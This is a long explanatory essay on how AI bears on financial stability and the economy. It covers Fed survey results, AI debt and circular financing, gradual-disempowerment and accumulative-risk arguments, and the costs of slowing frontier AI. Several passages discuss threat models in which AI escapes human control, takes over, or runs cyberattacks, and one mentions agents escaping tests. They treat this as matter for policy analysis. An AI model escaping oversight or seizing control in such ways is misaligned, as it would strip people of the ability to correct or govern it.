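Twice a year, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York ask a small group of financial professionals which shocks over the next 12 to 18 months would most damage the US financial system. The Federal Reserve publishes the answers in its financial stability report. According to PYMNTS's *Fed Survey Finds Increased Worries About AI’s Impact on Financial Stability*, the share who named AI rose from 30% in autumn 2025 to 50% in spring 2026. It then rose to 87% in autumn 2026.

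| Survey | Contacts | Named AI | Main worries about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 23 | 30% (about 7 people) | A change in investors' mood that causes share prices to fall |
| Spring 2026 | 20 | 50% (10 people) | High share prices, investment funded by debt, job losses |
| Autumn 2026 | 23 | 87% (20 people) | Cyberattacks, complex financing, disappointing AI earnings |

The autumn 2025 answers come from the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, and the spring answers come from its May 2026 edition. Schroeder's *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (2026) reports the most recent worries, and Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) gives the size of that sample.

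The increase from 10 of 20 people to 20 of 23 is larger than chance would usually produce in a random sample. But the New York Fed chooses its contacts, who work at places such as banks, brokers and investment funds, so they may not represent the whole industry. The same news stories might also have influenced them.

Other worries rose along with worry about AI. Between spring and autumn 2026, the share of survey contacts who named cyberattacks rose from 20% to 43%, and the share who named a fall in the price of risky assets rose from 35% to 52%. AI could contribute to both of these risks. Contacts can also name several risks, so the survey doesn't show which they would prioritize if they had time for only one.

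The survey is even weaker evidence about governments. The Federal Reserve states that the answers don't represent its views or the New York Fed's. They measure what market professionals fear and don't show how many supervisors work on those risks. The question also excludes most existential concerns, because it is limited to the financial system and to the next 18 months at most. A respondent who expected AI to escape human control in 2032 would have no reason to mention it.

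### Is there any direct evidence of a trade-off?

A direct test would need figures on how one government body divided its staff, budget or hearing time between existential and near-term AI risks over several years. Nobody appears to have published such figures. Agencies rarely report AI spending in those categories, and many activities belong in both. For example, testing whether a model can hack a bank helps protect financial stability, but it also measures an ability that could make loss of control more dangerous.

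Governments have occasionally changed priorities within a single institution. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. This put severe dangers ahead of a present harm, as critics of the focus on existential risk had feared. British data protection and equality regulators remained responsible for bias, so the total effort on it may not have fallen. The institute also works on cybercrime and advises the Bank of England about AI agents, so the change may have helped its work on financial risks.

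The European Central Bank postponed its technology questionnaire in 2026, which confirms that staff time is scarce. But in that case, work on one near-term financial risk displaced routine work on another, and concerns about extinction played no part.

New York may eventually provide better evidence of whether the two worries compete. Under the RAISE Act, a new office that oversees frontier developers will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. If the department cut bank examinations to fund the office, its budgets could show competition. Frontier AI work could instead improve financial supervision if the office had its own money and shared its technical experts with the bank examiners.

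For now, the two worries seem most likely to compete for senior politicians' time and for people who understand frontier models, who are scarce and can earn far more at AI companies than in government.

### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

People can reduce the competition by supporting measures that address both worries. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends that researchers who worry about near-term risks and those who worry about long-term risks make "incompletely theorized agreements". The phrase comes from constitutional law and means agreeing on what to do without agreeing on why. Governments with very different philosophies adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way.

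Stix and Maas think such an agreement makes sense when a practical problem is urgent and people are unlikely to settle their disagreement soon. They fear that if researchers treat policymakers' attention as a "zero-sum good", public quarrels would make politicians see them as rival interest groups and take both less seriously. A united group would have more influence and could also propose rules that remain useful as AI improves.

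Stix and Maas support this with historical examples. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on specific goals and kept in touch with officials and Soviet colleagues, which helped prepare the way for a 1972 treaty. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, argued bitterly in public in 2003, and Stix and Maas believe the researchers lost political influence as a result. A few chosen cases can't prove that unity works, though, and politicians may have had their own reasons for wanting a treaty.

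Their AI examples include limits on military uses and protection against AI-generated disinformation. The same approach could work for the risks of frontier models to banks. A bank supervisor and a person who fears extinction could both support a law requiring developers to report every AI agent that escaped a test, even if they disagreed about the probability of a catastrophe.

Stix and Maas admit that such agreements can be brittle. The two supporters of incident reporting might disagree about whether to publish the reports, because details that help safety researchers could also help criminals attack banks. They would be more likely to foresee this disagreement if they had discussed why they each supported reporting.

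An agreement can also replace a debate that people still need to have. If both groups settled quickly for incident reports, they might never discuss whether developers should need a licence, even though a longer argument might have persuaded them to support licensing. Stix and Maas acknowledge that their proposal assumes that AI policy is urgent and that the disagreement won't end soon, which some people would dispute.

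The worst result would be an agreement so vague that it required nothing. Governments in New Delhi endorsed "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" without saying what a developer would have to do differently. Stix and Maas recommend tying any agreement to specific policies. An agreement on incident reporting would then specify which events count, who must report them, to whom and by when.

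## Could economic damage from AI grow into an existential risk?

Economic damage from AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe, but even mass unemployment would not be one if people could recover from it. Some researchers think economic and existential risks are usually separated too sharply, and they describe three ways ordinary harms could lead to permanent disaster. AI could leave societies less able to deal with other dangers, smaller harms could build up until a shock caused a collapse, or people could slowly lose influence as AI replaced them. Unlike the standard argument about power-seeking AI, none of these requires an AI system that tries to take over.

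### AI as a risk factor

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) builds on the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, which may not threaten humanity's future by itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity could survive the war, but the fighting might push governments to develop or use more dangerous weapons.

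One of their chains begins with social media. Companies use AI to pick the posts that hold people's attention, and these often make people angry. The public becomes more polarised and worse informed, politicians become less willing to compromise, and trust in institutions falls. If a deadly pandemic then arrives, the government struggles to pass emergency laws and many people refuse vaccines. In another chain, countries race to develop AI, which increases tension between nuclear powers and tempts developers to neglect safety.

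Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen focus on power and information rather than jobs or markets, but economic losses would fit their account. They mention warnings that COVID-19 drew attention away from climate change and nuclear weapons. A government dealing with a banking crisis or mass unemployment might similarly have less money and time to prevent pandemics or test frontier models.

The weakest part of the argument is the size of the effect. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 over the coming century. Nobody has measured how much a race between countries would raise that chance. An increase of a tenth, to 11%, would matter a great deal, but the increase could be a hundred times smaller. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also leave out most of AI's benefits, so they don't estimate its net effect. AI that speeds up vaccine research might reduce the danger from pandemics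 by more than misinformation increases it.

### Harms that accumulate

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, where smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. Companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for an adequate universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs, trading programs make markets unstable, and fake media and surveillance have destroyed trust.

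An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash and people riot. Order is hard to restore because people no longer trust institutions or one another. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

In this chain of events, unemployment and unstable markets weaken society before the attack, and the market crash spreads the damage afterwards. A financial supervisor who watched only for herding or bank runs might miss the danger, because this crisis begins with a power cut.

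The least convincing step is the last one, from collapse to irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local failure can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. That example supports her claim that a crisis can spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent, since economies recovered. She also allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis that is much easier to defend, in which the accumulated harms are catastrophic rather than existential.

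Her main recommendation makes sense for either version. She wants monitoring bodies in different sectors to share data on emerging problems, much as financial regulators track systemic risk, and a central authority to oversee the most advanced AI.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions serve people partly because institutions need them. People influence institutions openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

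If AI replaced people in most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve them. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues expect the losses to reinforce one another. Companies that profited from automation could lobby for laws that encouraged more of it, and AI-generated media could make the public more willing to accept it.

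Besides replacing workers, AI systems might choose which businesses receive investment, in markets that move too fast for people to follow. People could then lose influence as investors and customers as well as workers.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but no longer direct the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which people lose their jobs and eventually can't afford to survive. It places much of the protection downstream, in how societies integrate AI and meet people's needs.

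### From fewer jobs to less political influence

Competition between companies could drive the job losses that later affect politics. Suppose an insurer replaces most of its claims staff with AI agents. Its costs fall, so rival insurers have to do the same or lose customers. Students stop training for the work, which makes the change harder to reverse. After earlier waves of automation, people moved into jobs that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could eventually do nearly all cognitive work, including most of the new jobs.

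The next step is a fall in labour's share of income, the part of a country's income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. This is not the same as a fall in wages, as a model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) makes clear. The model uses a number, σ, for how easily employers can substitute AI for workers:

- More AI lowers labour's share if σ is above 1.
- More AI lowers wages only if σ is above 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines.

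If α is one third, wages fall only when σ is above 3. When σ is between 1 and 3, AI raises wages by making the economy more productive, but workers get a smaller share of the total. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), using data on twelve industrialised countries, also estimates that further automation would raise average wages while reducing labour's share. However, average wages can rise even if many people lose their jobs, and σ may increase as AI learns to do more kinds of work.

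According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), about a third of what an employer spends on a worker goes to the government, which taxes profits and capital gains much less. The table shows a hypothetical economy in which the government collects a third of labour income and 15% of all other income.

| | Before AI | Partial automation | Near-full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 150 | 400 |
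| Labour's share | 60% | 50% | 5% |
| Workers' income before tax | 60 | 75 | 20 |
| Tax from labour | 20 | 25 | 7 |
| Tax from other income | 6 | 11 | 57 |
| Labour's share of tax | 77% | 69% | 10% |

Workers gain at first, then lose most of their income. Kulveit and colleagues give a similar illustration, in which wages grow and then collapse before automation is complete. By the last stage, the government collects more than twice as much tax as it did at the start. It could afford to support everyone but would barely depend on their work. If the owners of the AI moved their profits abroad, the government would collect only about 7 and could support hardly anyone.

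Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which gets much of its money from a source such as oil and so depends less on its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI use before governments lose their reason to care about their citizens. The tax would apply to tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Dave Friedman objects that AI companies could change how they count tokens, and that a tax on domestic companies would favour foreign ones.

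In the final step, people lose bargaining power and political influence. A strike has little force if the employer can use AI instead. Governments expanded education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers, and AI would reduce that need. AI-controlled forces might not refuse orders to attack protesters, as human police can. People could keep the right to vote while officials relied on AI to write, interpret and enforce the law.

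One remedy is to tax AI profits and share the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem from the economy to the state, because people would depend on the government for their income while the government depended less on them.

This political step is the weakest part of the argument. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents, responds that people would still be able to vote, regulate AI and redistribute income. Retired people already have considerable political influence in many democracies without working, although they live among people who do. Oil wealth doesn't always weaken democracy either, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons why governments might become less responsive, but they don't establish that elections would stop working or that people could never regain control.

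### What do jobs and wages show so far?

US unemployment was 4% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. But new claims for unemployment benefits had just fallen to their lowest level in more than 57 years, as The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* reports. Bill Adams, a bank economist quoted in Missoula Current's *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market* (2026), said this was not "the AI Jobspocalypse."

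Low unemployment is strong evidence against mass displacement so far, but it doesn't prove that AI has had no effect. The rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and the labour force shrank by about 1.04 million in a year. Economists say retirement and tighter immigration may be why. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* adds that the number of people outside the labour force who want a job fell by 547,000, to 5.5 million. That number would probably have risen if AI had made many people give up looking. But young people still find it very hard to get work, and spending on AI is supporting factory and construction jobs, which may hide losses elsewhere.

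Layoffs that companies attribute to AI look more alarming, but they are a small share of all US layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counted 75,321 job cuts announced by US employers in November (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). According to the German report *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), employers blamed AI for 20,992 of these, or 28%, and for 142,393 in the first eleven months of the year. The eleven-month total averages about 13,000 a month, less than 1% of the 1.6 million layoffs that the government counted in October.

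These are announced cuts, not completed layoffs. A company might also blame AI rather than admit to weak sales, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) casts doubt on such explanations. On the other hand, the count excludes jobs that companies never advertise because AI already does the work.

Labour's share of income is the measure closest to what Kulveit and colleagues worry about. US workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn't—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, down from a peak of about 58% in 1970. Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* puts labour's share at 52.8% for businesses outside farming in the second quarter, the lowest since 1947, after a steep fall since the start of 2025.

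The recent speed of the decline in labour's share of income fits the theory, but AI can't explain most of a trend that began in the 1970s. Economists also blame older technology, cheap imports, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) quotes Elise Gould of the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, who thinks the main reason is that workers lack the leverage to bid up their wages. Her explanation would support the link between bargaining power and labour's share, but workers can lose leverage without AI.

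The share can also fall without AI replacing anyone. In Taiwan it reached a record low of 41.27% in 2025, according to *GDP分配兩樣情* on the news site 聯合新聞網. Taiwanese officials say this is because the AI boom has enlarged the chip industry, which spends far more on equipment than on staff.

None of these figures can refute gradual disempowerment. The theory is hard to test because it allows wages and employment to hold up for years before they collapse. Kulveit and colleagues suggest better indicators, including AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision.

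### Could people recover?

Economies have recovered from every past financial crisis, including the Great Depression, and labour's share of US income rose for decades after the Second World War. This is good evidence that people could recover from a crash or a wave of layoffs caused by AI. It is weaker evidence that they could recover if the economy no longer needed workers, because employers and governments needed workers in all the earlier recoveries.

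Institutions may also adapt before the damage becomes permanent. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team for describing feedback that makes things worse while leaving out feedback that would slow the process. People organise when they feel threatened, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023. Jedlička also thinks the European Union's stronger worker protections might soften the shock there, so he doubts that disempowerment would be uniform and global.

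Politics still responds to economic discontent. Frustration with the cost of living was one reason voters gave Democrats control of Congress in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. But resistance doesn't always succeed. The machine-breakers, for example, had little lasting effect. Jedlička isn't entirely reassured by the prospect of resistance, and warns that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology itself did.

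Another objection is that the word "existential" loses its meaning if it covers every serious harm. Ord reserves it for a decisive moment in human history, not a combination of events that is bad in total. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a stricter test for gradual cases, in which people must lose meaningful influence over civilisation and permanently lose any realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI isn't enough, since people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules.

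By this test, a severe recession, 20% unemployment or a record low for labour's share of income would not be existential. A government that had automated its police, cancelled elections and left its citizens no way to remove it would come much closer, although other countries might remain free. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen largely avoid the objection because they call AI's present effects risk factors, not existential catastrophes.

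The distinction also affects which remedies make sense. Unemployment benefits and retraining help people who lose their jobs, but they wouldn't stop a government from ignoring citizens it no longer needed. To prevent that, Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems can own and strengthening democratic institutions. They admit that these measures would often sacrifice some of AI's economic value, which would give companies a reason to evade them and put countries that adopted them alone at a disadvantage.

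## Would slowing AI for safety harm the economy?

Slowing AI development could harm the US economy, because growth and share prices now depend heavily on AI investment. The damage might be small if companies kept building data centres and selling the models they already have. It could be severe if investors decided the boom was over and stopped investing.

### How much depends on AI spending

AI-related investment probably accounted for about half of US economic growth over the past year, according to Bloomberg estimates in NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*. The economy grew by roughly 2%, so AI investment added about one percentage point. Such estimates depend on how imported chips are counted, since these raise investment but add nothing to GDP because they are made abroad.

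AI investment adds to economic growth only when it increases, so its contribution can disappear even while spending stays high. Suppose AI investment rises from 3% of GDP to 4% in a year, which adds a percentage point to growth. If it stays at 4% the following year, builders are as busy as before, but AI investment adds nothing to growth. If it falls back to 3%, it takes a percentage point off growth.

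The stock market is also exposed to an AI slowdown. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and September 2026, the S&P 500 index of large US companies rose 93%, and NDTV attributes nearly three-quarters of the gain to 20 companies, most of them linked to AI. These companies are profitable, unlike many internet firms of the late 1990s. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had revenue of about $27 billion four years ago and expects about $410 billion this year. But Nvidia's revenue comes from other companies' AI spending, so it would fall if they cut back.

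Large technology companies used to pay for data centres out of their profits. In May an advisory panel at the New York Fed (2026) observed that their spending plans increasingly exceeded the cash they generated, so they had to borrow. The Federal Reserve's November financial stability report measured this borrowing. Schroeder gives the report's main figures, and Mint (2026) and Habertürk's *Fed'in raporu yapay zekanın finansal istikrara yönelik riskler arasında öne çıktığını gösterdi* (2026) add details. The amounts below overlap, so they can't be added together.

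| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing-related debt issued in 2026, up to October | $680 billion, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 |
| Share of investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies | About 31%, up from less than 6% in 2023 |
| Publicly traded computing-related debt outstanding | More than $1.1 trillion |
| Guarantees and contract commitments of seven large technology companies | More than $2 trillion |
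| The same companies' leases that have not yet begun | Nearly $1 trillion |
| The largest US banks' exposure to technology firms, data centres and related utilities | Close to $1 trillion |

The Fed estimates that debt, guarantees and future leases could together exceed $3 trillion. This is not a forecast of losses, since companies would have to pay the full amount of their guarantees only if every borrower they support defaulted and the collateral was worthless. Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’* adds that companies usually report these obligations without discounting them, so $1 billion of rent due in 15 years counts the same as $1 billion due tomorrow.

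Some of the borrowing is hard for investors to see. A letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), describes how a separate legal entity raised nearly $30 billion, mostly in debt, to build a data centre for Meta. Meta will lease the building, and its rent will repay the investors. The debt doesn't appear on Meta's balance sheet, although the lenders are relying on Meta to pay.

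### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier gives a customer money that the customer then spends on the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker buys a $10 billion stake in a new AI company, which spends all of the money on the chipmaker's chips. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker can report a $7 billion profit on the sale, even though nobody outside the two companies has paid for any AI.

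When a chipmaker owns a stake in an AI company that buys its chips, investors may see the rising sales and value both companies more highly, making it easier to raise another round of money. But if the AI company never attracts enough paying customers, the chipmaker loses both a buyer and the value of its stake. The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" of falling shares, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never arrives, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

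In his November speech, Barr put such investments by chipmakers and large cloud companies at more than $100 billion. Richter (2026), in *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*, quotes him explaining that this is a small part of the investors' balance sheets but critical for the firms that receive it. Barr also described a less direct version in which a large company guarantees the resale value of chips that a weaker company uses as collateral for a loan. The weaker company can then borrow more cheaply and buy more chips.

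Some of Anthropic's suppliers bought shares alongside ordinary investors in its November offering. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls* reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Google took part in a $26 billion private sale alongside the public one. Anthropic rents computing capacity from Microsoft and Google, so some of the money they invested may return to them as payment.

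None of this is necessarily improper. Carmakers have long lent money to their customers. The Fed also sees an advantage, since the richest companies could absorb losses that would otherwise hit the wider financial system. But Schroeder reports that the Fed also warned that those companies' exposure to a downturn could be "substantially larger" than it appears from their balance sheets.

### How a slowdown could spread

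Suppose the leading AI companies agreed to train new models half as often. The damage could spread in five steps:

1. The companies order fewer chips and postpone some data centres, so investment falls.
2. Chipmakers, builders and power suppliers lower their profit forecasts.
3. Investors sell shares in all of these companies, and forced sales by indebted funds push prices down further.
4. Data-centre firms with weak credit can't replace loans that fall due. Some default, and the large companies that guaranteed their collateral have to pay.
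5. People with smaller savings spend less, and businesses that sell to them cut investment or jobs.

The fifth step could be large. A $10 trillion fall in the value of shares would be less than a third of what the S&P 500 has gained since ChatGPT appeared. If households then cut yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, consumption would fall by $300 billion a year, or about 1% of US GDP. This would be on top of the direct loss of investment.

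Barr described both routes to lower growth, but he was less worried about direct losses on AI debt, because debt still funds a limited part of the boom. He was more concerned about hedge funds. Schroeder reports that their borrowing relative to their own money is the highest since the Fed began collecting the data in 2013. Large banks have plenty of capital to absorb losses, although some lend to those funds.

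Disappointing AI profits could also start this chain of events, even if no company delayed a model for safety. Barr added that there might be no downturn if demand for AI catches up with the capacity companies are building.

### How markets and governments reacted to the pacing proposal

Chip shares had been recovering when Amodei published his pacing proposal on 12 September, and NDTV reports that the debate helped end the recovery. The main US index of chip companies was then 19% below its peak on 22 June, nearly three months before the proposal, so the proposal can't have caused all of the fall.

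Other signs of trouble came first. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 11% between 2 June and 29 July as investors questioned the cost of the AI boom. On 29 August Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that the index could drop by as much as 50% if the spending didn't pay off. Nvidia's shares traded at 16 times expected profits, about half their average over the previous four years.

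Interest rates were rising as well. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, which influences what companies pay to borrow, had recently passed 5% for the first time since 2007. Higher rates also make future profits less valuable today. At a 4% rate, $100 of profit due in ten years is worth about $68 now, but at 5% it is worth about $61. Shares in companies that expect most of their profits far in the future can therefore fall when rates rise, even without any news about AI.

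AI companies' borrowing may have contributed to the rise in interest rates. Business Standard's *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026) cites an estimate that major AI companies had issued about $320 billion in bonds this year, equal to 68% of the US government's new long-term borrowing. If a slowdown reduced this borrowing, rates might fall, helping homebuyers and other businesses. This would offset some of the damage, though probably not quickly enough to prevent a sudden fall in share prices.

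A clearer test came on 30 November, when Anthropic said it would delay training its next model. Its shares rose 15.9% that day (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so investors don't always punish a company for slowing down. But rumours spread that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic hadn't confirmed the rumours and some experts were sceptical, but the rumours could have made the company look more valuable. A six-week delay at one company is also weak evidence of how investors would react to a long, industry-wide slowdown, which would affect chipmakers much more.

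Governments were less receptive than Anthropic's shareholders. President Trump wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China", and in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Despite Trump's claim about China, its foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering", and the state newspaper *China Daily* objected that a global safety framework without China was "not quite global".

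At the end of September, Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with AI companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. At the signing, Trump said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). The accord allows for its safeguards to become law later, and Amodei says the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither government has agreed to slow AI, so investors have not yet had to react to an official slowdown.

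### Would slower progress slow the use of AI?

People who expect serious damage point out that investors have already paid for years of rapid growth. Anthony Saglimbene, chief market strategist at the financial firm Ameriprise, told Bloomberg that slower AI development would probably reduce capital spending and would "reset the profit expectations for the entire ecosystem". Jim Morrow, who runs the investment firm Callodine, said there were "just so many things to unravel if it starts".

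Such a reversal could be hard to undo. A company can restart a training run within weeks, but lenders who have lost money may stay away for years, and builders who lose one project will move to another. Barr recalled that some fibre-optic cable laid in the 1990s sat unused for years after the telecoms boom ended. Idle AI chips may be a bigger problem, because newer chips can make them obsolete.

Others reply that businesses could keep adopting AI for years without better models. Maya Mikhailov, head of Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models to begin with". She also thinks a slowdown could raise AI companies' profits, since training costs billions of dollars and selling existing models brings in more money.

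Anthropic's sales seem to contradict Mikhailov. More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. But PYMNTS also cites data showing that the top 1% of businesses provide the vast majority of AI companies' business revenue. She could be right about most customers even if the few that spend the most want the newest model.

The 80% figure also doesn't measure how much these customers would spend if no new model appeared. Many may switch to each new version because it is better, or to avoid falling behind a competitor that uses it. If only one company slowed down, some of its customers would move to its rivals, but if every company did, customers would have no better model to switch to and might keep paying for the one they had. An industry-wide slowdown could therefore cost each AI company less than slowing down alone, provided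 that developers of cheap downloadable models also took part.

The economic effect also depends on what people mean by slowing down. Amodei says pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. Halving that rate would only return the company to its pace in 2025, when the investment boom was already well under way. Investors might still be disappointed, because they now expect more.

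Moderately slowing AI development is much less dangerous to the economy than banning the use of advanced AI. Companies would still need data centres to serve customers, and they could use some of the capacity freed by slower training for safety research. The main risk is that investors lose confidence, because a fall in share prices could strain borrowers even if businesses were using as much AI as before.

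### Would it cost less to slow down early?

If AI companies will have to slow down at some point, there is a financial case for doing it before they take on more debt. Suppose a data-centre company borrows $10 billion at the start of each year to buy chips, and the chips lose 30% of their original price every year. For simplicity, the company repays none of the loans.

| When the slowdown comes | Total debt | Value of the chips | Debt not covered by chips |
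|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | $10 billion | $7 billion | $3 billion |
| After two years | $20 billion | $11 billion | $9 billion |
| After three years | $30 billion | $12 billion | $18 billion |

The debt triples between the first and third years, but the uncovered part becomes six times as large because the older chips have lost most of their value. A real company would repay some debt from its revenue, and it might have no shortfall if demand grew fast enough.

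Credit markets may already be less able to cope with an AI slowdown than they were a year ago. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reports that some lenders have become reluctant to take on more AI debt and that companies have shelved some planned bond sales. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, has warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans that fall due between 2027 and 2029. A slowdown in those years could come when many of them need new money.

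A planned slowdown would also give borrowers some warning. If governments shut down frontier models after a disaster, companies would have to cut spending immediately, while investors were already frightened. But an early slowdown would certainly reduce growth and delay benefits such as medical advances, while a forced one may never happen. Slowing early makes most financial sense if a forced slowdown is likely later, or if AI revenue is unlikely to grow enough to cover the debt.

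### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's securities filing shows one company facing both kinds of worry. In its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). In an earlier draft, 80 of the 261 pages were about risks (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026).

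Companies that sell shares list every risk they can think of, partly because investors can sue over an important omission, so these warnings are not new evidence that AI could cause extinction. Trevor Noren, an investment analyst, told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question for investors was how misbehaving models would affect Anthropic's ability to grow.

By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $16.96 billion per quarter. The contracts extend over many years, and Anthropic expects to grow. But thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic must pay for much of the capacity "regardless of actual usage".

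Under one agreement, Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month for computing from December. That is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter.

Anthropic's customers mostly pay by usage, while many of its costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could leave it short of cash and increase the risk of default. Anthropic also said its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious rivals. A long slowdown would therefore be expensive for Anthropic unless its rivals slowed too.

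In the short run, Anthropic can afford some caution. thezvi calculates that it had about $131 billion in cash and investments at the end of June, and the November share sales brought in roughly $105 billion more. The founders also hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders can't easily force them to speed up. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and not to "bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

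The founders' control makes this promise more believable, but Anthropic still has to pay its bills. thezvi also concluded from the filing that Anthropic's business plan relies on using AI to build better AI, which Amodei wants to limit. He took the filing to mean that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic would limit the pace of its work only if the whole industry did. Anthropic went somewhat further in November, when it decided to delay a model on its own.

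### Is an agreement to slow down illegal?

Companies could reduce the cost of slowing down by doing it together, but competition law may prevent this. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

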